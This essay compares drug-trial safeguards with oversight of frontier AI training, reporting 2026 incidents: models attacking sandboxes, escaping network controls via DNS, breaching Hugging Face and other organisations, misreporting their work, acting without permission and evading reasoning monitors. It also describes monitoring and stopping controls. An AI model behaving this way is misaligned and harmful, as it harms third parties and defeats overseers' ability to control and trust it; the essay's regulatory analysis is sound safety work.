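In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health began giving 15 patients fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, for a planned 24 weeks. The standard animal studies had not shown liver damage comparable to that seen in this trial, and earlier human trials had lasted no more than four weeks.

In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 1995 that seven patients had severe liver injury. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

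The drug had slowly damaged mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Later laboratory work suggested that a protein carries fialuridine into human mitochondria but not into rodent mitochondria. A lower first dose would not have revealed the harm, because it took weeks to appear. Some early signs of liver trouble also looked like the hepatitis the patients already had.

TGN1412 failed much faster. It was an antibody designed to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, and its developer, TeGenero, tested it in London in 2006 with the British regulator's permission. The FDA had no part in the decision, but its dose calculation is easy to apply here. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg. The FDA's factor for monkeys is 12, which gives an equivalent human dose of about 16 mg/kg and a starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, 16 times lower.

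Staff gave the antibody to six healthy men, a few minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes the men became ill as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. All six suffered multiple organ failure but survived after intensive care.

Researchers later found that certain T cells in the monkeys lacked the receptor that the antibody targets, while the same cells in humans have it. The monkeys' tolerance of a large dose was therefore almost no guide to how people would react, and applying a safety factor to that dose could not correct the mistake. An expert group set up by the British government estimated that the dose would have occupied about 90% of the men's receptors. The group recommended that trials of similarly high-risk drugs start from the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans, and leave time between dosing one volunteer and the next.

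### How well animals predict harm in people

*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson et al., 2000) examined how reliably animal tests predict harm to humans, using 221 cases of human toxicity from 150 compounds, supplied by 12 drug companies. Animal tests had shown harm in the corresponding organ system in 71% of the cases. Counting only tests on rodents, the figure was 43%, and counting only tests on other animals, it was 63%. The tests did best at predicting effects on the blood, gut and heart, and poorly at predicting effects on the skin.

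All of these compounds had harmed people, so the study couldn't measure how often animal tests give false alarms or how reliably a clean result predicts safety in people. Monticello and colleagues (2017) examined both questions with data on 182 drugs. When animals showed harm in an organ system, people in early trials did too in 43% of cases, and when animals showed none, people showed none in 86%.

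Combined with the study's other results, the 86% implies that people escaped harm in a given organ system about 80% of the time overall, so a clean animal result raised that probability by only about six percentage points. First trials are usually safe anyway, largely because investigators raise the dose cautiously. Animal results help them choose the dose and decide what to watch for.

### What smaller models can predict

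For an AI model, the quantity that developers can forecast best is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers train several small models and fit a curve such as

L = a × C^(−b) + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used, and the other numbers come from the fit. Suppose c is 1.7, b is 0.05, and a small run reaches a loss of 2.2. A run with 1,000 times the computing power should then reach about 2.05. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

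Loss is only loosely related to what people want to know about a model. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capabilities based partly on perplexity, a measure calculated directly from the loss. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL training is one of the main sources of such improvements.

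Capabilities are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that as the loss fell, performance improved predictably on only 39% of the tasks they checked. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Predictions are more accurate for easier questions, such as which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) used small models to predict this and was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the large models had only one billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and choosing the better dataset doesn't require knowing what the model will be able to do.

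Early results from an RL run may also help predict its later results. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to the first half of a run that used 100,000 hours of chip time, and the curve closely predicted the second half. But they measured success on new problems of the kind used in training, and a regulator would worry more about what the model learns that nobody meant to teach it.

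Behaviour unrelated to the training data is the hardest to forecast. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. Tests of the original model would not have revealed this.

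In a less artificial example, OpenAI tested whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would cheat by attacking the security systems around it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Anyone extrapolating from those two models would have expected the next one to behave at least as well.

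GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled its release. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, improved on some of these problems but not all. The system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

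These results come from a few models at one company, and the tests differed, so they can't provide a hit rate like the one for animal studies. They do show that a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next, even when the same company trains both. A regulator deciding whether to allow an RL run would therefore have to rely less on forecasts of the model's behaviour and more on which systems the model could access and how quickly someone could stop it.

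### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision about its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could resume.

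The company also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, it tightened its sandboxes, attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The pause followed from OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

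OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed the two-week pause. The largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

In the new monitoring system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, which is a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

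OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

On 20 September, a research model in training got round the network controls by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It gained limited access to the internet and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October fits 20 September.

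Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One exercise exposed a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI also barred its frontier training runs from accessing the live internet. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

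These pauses cost OpenAI time and money, and no regulator had ordered them. The company also held its largest run before that run had done any harm, partly because it lacked evidence. But it had judged its new controls good enough to restart in August, and within a month a model had found a way through the network barrier. It is unclear whether this model was part of the restarted run, but the controls were weaker than OpenAI had thought in either case.

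### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, while its training was stopped, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI recommends that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case of the kind the nuclear and aviation industries use, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

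The post first deals with technical safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several:

- People and AI agents review the training tasks, so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating.
- Automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise training could teach the model to disguise it.
- Records of what the agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
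- A live monitor pauses the run automatically and calls a member of staff if it detects serious misbehaviour.

Developers should also use checkpoints from the run itself to attack the sandbox. This partly makes up for not having the finished model to test at the start, because a checkpoint from halfway through the run is fairly similar to it. The developer can find out whether that checkpoint can escape before training it further.

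In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi proposes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve a training run. Staff would also write dissents as pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. The developer should be able to pause the run and return to an earlier checkpoint. The post also covers investigating incidents, finding their causes and disclosing them to the public.

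The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extended the idea. It divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is closer to drug law's sequence of permissions, except that OpenAI does the reviews itself.

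The idea that developers should justify training as well as release predates these incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which included training it. But most work since then has concentrated on deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. An aeroplane's safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and his co-authors also object to making a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's September guidelines are open to that objection because they treat the RL run on its own.

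Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval. He also thinks that blocking only dangerous deployments could mean slowing development too late.

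His point about timing is weaker against a safety case that a developer must make before training. The objection about theory is harder to answer, although training allows a simpler argument. The developer only has to show that the model can't reach anything important if it behaves badly. The September escape is a reason to doubt that argument too, but people can at least test a sandbox before the run begins.

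### How the pauses differ from a clinical hold

OpenAI's reasons for pausing were much like the FDA's grounds for a hold. The FDA can impose a hold because of an unreasonable risk of harm, which the Hugging Face attack suggested, or because of missing information, which is similar to the lack of evidence about alignment. The two cases differ mainly in who made the decisions.

| | OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's September pause | Clinical hold |
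|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | The FDA, usually the head of the division reviewing the drug |
| Grounds | The July attack, Astra's possible Critical hacking ability, and too little evidence of alignment | A model in training reached the internet | One or more grounds listed in the regulations |
| Length | Two weeks for models intended for release; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Until the FDA is satisfied |
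| What had to change | OpenAI's new safety and security requirements had to be in place | OpenAI blocked internet access and fixed the flaws that its agents found | The sponsor must deal with every problem the FDA has identified |
| Who could lift it | OpenAI | OpenAI | The FDA |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't name anyone who ordered the pause or approved the restart.

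An AI company can act faster than a regulator and knows its own systems better. Delay also hurts the company, which gives it a reason to accept weaker evidence that a problem is fixed. A drug sponsor under a clinical hold has the same incentive but has to convince a regulator that doesn't share it.

OpenAI has since let more outsiders examine its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in them. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

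In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest RL run. Another, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. These arrangements let outsiders see the evidence and criticise it in public. The published descriptions do not mention any power to stop a run or keep one stopped, the power that makes a clinical hold effective.

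### What a filing for an RL run might look like

The following filing is an illustration. The developer, the run and all the figures are invented, and no law currently requires such a document. The filing follows the order of an IND where possible, with tool access in place of dose.

| Item | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To train an existing model to repair faults in large software projects, working alone for up to eight hours. |
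| Scale | 40 million attempts over ten weeks. A larger or longer run needs an amendment. |
| Tool access | Level 1: the model can run code but has no network, for the first 200,000 attempts. Level 2: it can use a simulated internet. Level 3: it can read stored copies of 20 software libraries. The developer does not request live internet access. |
| Results from smaller runs | In 200,000 attempts, a smaller model tried to get round a restriction 31 times and never left the sandbox. The developer's best existing model attacked the sandbox for two weeks and found four flaws, which staff have fixed. Full records are available for inspection. |
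| Monitoring | An automated monitor reads every action. Staff plant fake violations each day to check that it works, and they read 500 randomly chosen transcripts. |
| Stopping rules | Any unauthorised connection to an outside system stops the whole run. The run also pauses if the model tries to get round restrictions more than once in 3,000 attempts, or if the monitor fails for ten minutes. |
| Responsible persons | The head of the run; a safety officer who can stop it without the head's agreement; and the people who judged the evidence, with their qualifications. |

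The smaller runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If 200,000 attempts produce no escapes, the true escape rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 200,000, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, 40 million attempts would produce 600 escapes. To rule out an expected escape in the full run, the developer would first need about 120 million attempts without an escape, three times as many as in the full run. The calculation also assumes that the larger model will behave like the smaller one, which the record of the Astra models gives little reason to believe.

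This makes the staged plan more important. At the same escape rate, the first 200,000 attempts, run with no network connected, would produce about three escapes, and the stopping rule would apply after the first. The British experts who reviewed the TGN1412 trial similarly wanted time between volunteers, so that dosing could stop after the first bad reaction. An RL run that begins with thousands of simultaneous attempts at full tool access is more like the trial itself, in which all six men were infused within minutes of each other.

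Limiting a model's tool access is an imperfect substitute for limiting a drug's dose. A drug's sponsor can calculate that 49 mg is a tenth of the estimated equivalent dose, but nobody can calculate how much less dangerous a simulated internet is than the real one. A model may also escape its sandbox, so a reviewer should judge the plan by the most the model could reach if it escaped, and ask for evidence from attacks on the sandbox by the strongest models available. That evidence is limited because the training run may produce a model that is better at attacking the sandbox than any of those tested.

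## Consent and risk to third parties

The hypothetical filing for an RL run lists the people responsible for the run, but not the people whose systems the model might reach if it escaped. In a drug's first human trial, nearly everyone at risk is identified and can refuse to take part.

### Informed consent and IRB review

Before giving anyone the drug, the investigators must explain that the study is research, what will happen and for how long, which risks they foresee, and what other treatments exist. They must tell volunteers that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without penalty. If the trial carries more than minimal risk, they must explain whether an injured volunteer would get treatment or compensation. The consent form may not waive a volunteer's right to sue for negligence.

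Few volunteers can judge data from rat studies, so the institutional review board (IRB) must also approve the trial. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not vote on a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board must find that the investigators have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the possible benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce.

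A clinical trial needs both approval from an institutional review board (IRB) and the consent of its participants. Someone willing to accept an unreasonable risk still can't join a trial that the board has rejected, and the board's approval doesn't oblige anyone to join.

Risk to healthy volunteers is the hardest to justify, because the drug can't improve their health. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* even describes the goal of their trials as inducing harm, to find out how much of a drug people tolerate. The usual justification is that investigators keep the harm small and society benefits from the results.

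Volunteers in Phase I trials seem to think about the risks fairly carefully. *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* (Fisher, Monahan and Walker, 2019) reports interviews with 178 volunteers, who considered the type of drug, the dose, the medical procedures, the pay and how far they trusted the clinic. They also relied on what the staff told them during the consent process. A volunteer's agreement is therefore only as good as that information, which is why it mattered that Jesse Gelsinger's consent form omitted the monkey deaths.

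One weakness is that boards review each study separately, while some people join trial after trial. Little is known about the risks of doing this for years.

### How often Phase 1 trials harm volunteers

In 2015 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the BMJ of 394 Phase 1 trials with healthy volunteers. The trials took place between 2004 and 2011 at Pfizer's three dedicated sites, in Belgium, Singapore and the United States, and none tested cancer drugs. Penn Today, the news service of Emanuel's university, reported 11,028 participants. Some people joined more than once, so the trials involved 4,620 individuals.

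There were 34 serious adverse events, or about three per 1,000 participants. The drug caused 11 of them, or about one per 1,000 participants, and the study procedures caused seven. The other 16 were unrelated to either, and four happened to people taking a placebo. No volunteer died or suffered a lasting disability because of a drug.

About 64% of participants had at least one adverse event, most often a headache, and 85% of the events were mild.

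These results come from one large company's own sites, so they may not apply to less experienced sponsors. They also can't rule out rare disasters. People in the same trial take the same drug, so their risks aren't independent, and it is safer to count trials than participants. In the TGN1412 trial, for example, all six men who received the antibody nearly died. With no disasters in 394 trials, the true rate could still be about one trial in 130. By comparison, if none of 11,028 independent participants died, the highest plausible risk of death would be about one in 3,700.

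Anyone can do these calculations because sponsors record how many people take part in a trial and what happens to them. Nobody knows how many people are at risk from an AI model with a route to the internet.

### Two disclosures in July 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards while testing how well they could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release.

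Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners.

Hugging Face's security staff had detected and stopped the activity on their systems before OpenAI contacted the company. OpenAI shut down the research prototype, restricted access to it, tightened the controls on its infrastructure, and later paused some of its training. It also gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work.

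On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical account, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had commissioned the outside analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Earlier events also matter, because OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). There had been earlier warnings in Gelsinger's trial too.

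OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it notified the affected organisations.

Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had each gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's real systems while behaving as though they were still in a simulated exercise. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

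Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The earliest incident went unreported for about three months or more. Drug law's reporting deadlines would not have shortened this delay, because they start only once the sponsor has the information. In a drug trial, the sponsor usually gets that information quickly, because a doctor is watching the volunteer and both know about the drug. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had no reason to look for effects of the tests.

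Three incidents in 141,000 runs and 34 serious events among 11,028 volunteers measure different things, so the lower rate for runs doesn't by itself show lower risk. One run can affect a company with many customers, and Anthropic found only the incidents that appeared in its records. However, a breached server is generally much less serious than an injured liver.

### Third parties in drug law

Drug law mostly protects people inside the trial. The grounds for a hold on a Phase 1 trial don't mention outsiders. Under federal rules, institutional review boards (IRBs) should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained in a study. An AI developer could copy the IRB system faithfully and still have nobody responsible for protecting third parties such as Hugging Face.

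One partial exception is in the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires the manufacturing section of an IND to include either an environmental assessment or a claim that the application belongs to a category that doesn't need one. INDs normally fall into such a category, so most sponsors write only a sentence or two, but they must still justify leaving out the assessment.

Some gene therapies and vaccines pose a more direct risk because they contain live viruses or bacteria. A treated person can shed these in saliva, urine or faeces and may infect somebody else. The FDA advises developers of such gene therapies to measure how much patients shed and for how long. If the shedding could endanger others, patients may have to take precautions, such as avoiding people with weak immune systems.

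Gene-therapy research at institutions with federal funding has also long required review by a biosafety committee, which considers risks to staff and the surrounding community. At least two members must come from outside the institution to represent that community. The committee is probably the closest thing drug research has to a standing body that represents third parties.

The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine could spread from a vaccinated child to other people and immunise them. But very rarely, it regained its strength and paralysed the child or a close contact. The United States stopped using the vaccine routinely in 2000, by which time an injected one that couldn't spread was available.

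Carpenter and Ezell think regulators can manage the contagious risks of biological products because infectious-disease specialists know many of the warning signs. Specialists also know roughly whom a virus shed by a patient might reach, starting with the patient's household. It would have been much harder to predict that a test inside OpenAI would reach Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell also expect AI risks to spread so widely that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs.

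Neither exception gives people outside the trial a say. The flatmate of someone who receives an experimental live vaccine doesn't sign a consent form, and the ordinary 30-day rule still applies to the trial.

### Emergency research without consent

In one kind of emergency, drug law lets investigators experiment on people who have not agreed. For example, a new drug might limit brain damage if a patient receives it within two hours of a head injury. The patients are unconscious, their families may be miles away, and nobody can know in advance who will be injured.

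FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement for emergency research. Doctors were using many emergency treatments that had not been properly tested, because testing them without patients' consent was ethically difficult. Later trials found that some of these treatments did not work or did harm, according to FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011). A complete ban on the research would therefore also have hurt patients.

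The conditions appear in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An IRB, with the agreement of a doctor who has no part in the trial, must find that:

- the patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients can't consent, there is no time to ask a legal representative, and the investigators have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand;
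- the treatment might directly benefit the patients, animal and other studies support this, and the risks are reasonable;
- the trial would not be practicable if the investigators had to get consent.

The trial must also include safeguards that an ordinary one may lack. Its organisers consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They publish the plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts, and the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. While the treatment could still work, the investigators try to reach a legal representative, or a relative if they can't, who can refuse on the patient's behalf. As soon as possible, somebody must tell the patient or the family what happened and that the patient can withdraw.

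If an IRB turns the trial down, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other IRB considering the same trial or a similar one, so it can't quietly approach one board after another until it finds a lenient one.

Finally, the Code of Federal Regulations removes the sponsor's default permission to start the trial. The sponsor must file a separate IND, even if it already has one for the same drug, and wait for the FDA to authorise the trial in writing. The agency is supposed to reply within 30 days, but if it misses that deadline, the trial still cannot start.

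Sponsors are also supposed to enroll these patients late in testing. The FDA expects Phase 1 trials to enroll people who can consent, since such trials rarely offer a direct benefit, and it may want the same for Phase 2.

### Whether AI work should follow the emergency rule

Someone could argue from this rule to a rule for AI:

1. The FDA can let an ordinary trial begin by default partly because everyone who receives the drug has agreed to it.
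2. When patients can't agree, the trial needs written authorisation.
3. Some AI training and testing puts outsiders at serious risk without their agreement.
4. So a developer should need written authorisation before beginning that work.

The first step is an interpretation, since the regulations don't explain the ordinary default this way, but it fits how they treat children. Parents can give permission for a child to join a trial, and the 30-day default normally still applies. The default doesn't apply when there may be nobody to ask for consent.

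The argument fits less well with live vaccines. A volunteer's flatmate may be exposed without being asked, yet the sponsor doesn't need written authorisation. Defenders could reply that this risk is usually small and that specialists understand it. That may be right, but it means drug law has no general rule requiring written permission to endanger a third party, so the argument has to rest on the reason for the emergency rule.

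If FDA reviewers don't finish reviewing an ordinary IND in time, the IRB can still reject the trial, and volunteers can still decline to take part after reading the consent form. The regulator's silence is tolerable because others can refuse. When an AI test exposes outsiders to risk, there may be no ethics committee, and the outsiders don't know there is anything to refuse. If the regulator is also silent, the only remaining check is the developer's own judgement.

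The second step is a statement of the law. The third is true of at least some work, because Hugging Face did not agree to be part of OpenAI's evaluation. But developers could often ask for consent. If a model needs to practise on real websites, the developer can get permission from their owners, as security testers already do from the companies that hire them. The FDA's preference for consenting patients in early trials suggests that a developer could first try a model on systems whose owners have agreed, and seek authorisation to put others at risk only if that work can't answer the question.

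Even if all three steps hold, emergency patients differ from AI's third parties in two important ways. First, investigators can't name the patients in advance, but they know who has received the drug as soon as a paramedic gives it. They can then treat these patients, tell them what happened and stop if something goes wrong. A developer may never learn whom its model has affected. Second, the drug may save the patients' lives, whereas Hugging Face had nothing to gain from being attacked. AI research may benefit society, including through better computer security, but emergency research must offer a direct benefit to the patients.

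This objection shows that the emergency rule fits AI badly, but the differences make developers' position worse. The rule would not allow a sponsor to test a drug on unconscious strangers who could not benefit from it and whom the sponsor could not find afterwards. Applied literally, it would also forbid AI work that endangers outsiders, even if a regulator approved it.

Such a ban would also rule out test flights over houses and learner drivers on public roads, since the people they put at risk never agreed to it. Societies accept many small risks to strangers and manage them through safety rules, insurance and lawsuits. Judging a risk imposed without consent therefore also requires some idea of how likely and how severe the harm is. Ordinary law is probably enough for small harms, but it seems reasonable to require written authorisation for activities that risk harm that money can't undo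 or that could affect a great many people.

As with network access during training, whether this rule applies should depend on what the model could reach if its sandbox failed, because OpenAI had not given direct internet access to the models that attacked Hugging Face. Almost any version of the rule should cover a test that turns off a capable model's safeguards to measure how well it hacks.

Some of the other protections in emergency research transfer better than others.

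| Protection in emergency research | Possible version for AI work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the community | Consult companies that host websites, run networks or respond to hacking | The "community" could include everyone online |
| Publishing the plans beforehand | Publish the purpose, the safeguards and the worst plausible harm | Technical details could help attackers |
| An independent committee that monitors the data | Outside experts see results during the run | The experts need access to confidential systems |
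| Trying to reach a relative | Ask the owners of any system the model is meant to use | This does nothing for victims nobody foresaw |
| Telling the patient afterwards | Promptly tell every organisation affected | The developer may not know which organisations they are |
| Written authorisation | The regulator must agree before the work begins | The regulator needs enough skilled staff to reply on time |

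Telling victims afterwards is the easiest of these to justify. It requires no forecast, reveals little to attackers before a test, and would help organisations like the two that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems. Anthropic notified all three organisations within three days of finding the incidents, so a short deadline looks feasible once a developer knows what has happened. To find out, the developer would have to keep good records and search them without waiting for a competitor to disclose a problem.

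### Whether staff can stand in for trial subjects

An AI company might reply that its own employees are the volunteers when a model is used internally. They know the model is experimental and understand it better than most trial subjects understand a drug, and the company knows who they are.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, employees who run a drug trial for their company are investigators, not subjects. Similarly, an engineer who gives a coding agent a task and watches the result acts mainly as an investigator, because the engineer directs the experiment and other people may suffer its effects.

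The engineer can also be a subject. If the agent deletes the engineer's own files or gives bad advice, the person harmed is the one who chose to use it. For harms like these, the company's argument is fairly good. Employees may feel unable to refuse a tool their manager expects them to use, whereas a trial volunteer can leave without penalty. But a company could address that by making unreleased models optional to use. Paying people doesn't in itself make their consent worthless, since healthy trial volunteers are paid too.

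A person's consent doesn't cover harms to anyone else. A man who joins a trial of a live vaccine can accept the risk to himself, but not on behalf of his flatmate. Similarly, an engineer can't consent on behalf of Hugging Face, or of a customer who will run the code. The problem can arise even inside the company. In one of the incidents OpenAI described in July, a model tried to enter the machines of employees who had not started the session. Their employer could agree to that risk because it controls the machines, but it can't do so for a server that belongs to someone else.

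Employees may also be poor representatives of outsiders' interests. They often own shares in the company, and a more capable model makes their work easier. An IRB would not let a member with a comparable interest vote on a trial. Staff can still help third parties a great deal by noticing odd behaviour early and reporting it, which is the job drug law gives to investigators.

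## Fixed drugs, changing models and the limits of testing

Someone has to measure a risk before anyone can sensibly accept or authorise it. The FDA can usually measure a drug's risks because it knows exactly which product it is judging and has good ways to test it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation depends on conditions like these, and that frontier AI may not meet them yet.

### What approval regulation needs

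Carpenter and Ezell's main conditions are that:

- the regulator can identify the product;
- the regulator can identify the firms that make it;
- tests can find the product's risks and measure them;
- outsiders can see that a firm is testing its product;
- outsiders can see that a firm is developing or selling one.

In medicine, other institutions help meet these conditions. Insurers usually pay only for listed drugs from licensed providers, so it is hard to build a large business on a secret medicine. Hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians know about trials.

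AI partly meets the conditions about firms and observation. The companies that build the largest models are well known, and few others can afford to compete with them. But a smaller company can build a product on someone else's model and change its risks without having the expertise or access to test the result properly. AI also receives little oversight. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with American banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators see hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter.

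A government could fix much of this with money, reporting duties and enough inspectors. The conditions about the product and the tests are harder to meet, because the difficulties come from how models work.

### One model, two scores

Rats, trial volunteers and eventual customers all receive the same active molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. A company that changes the molecule has a different drug.

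A model's weights are just as definite at any one moment, since every copy is identical. But a developer or customer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Even a little fine-tuning can have surprising effects. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give disturbing answers to unrelated questions. People can also change the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and passes it information, without changing the weights.

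GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, show how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in September 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

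| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

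Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with software its own maker designed. Many news reports unfairly compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a big improvement over Sol.

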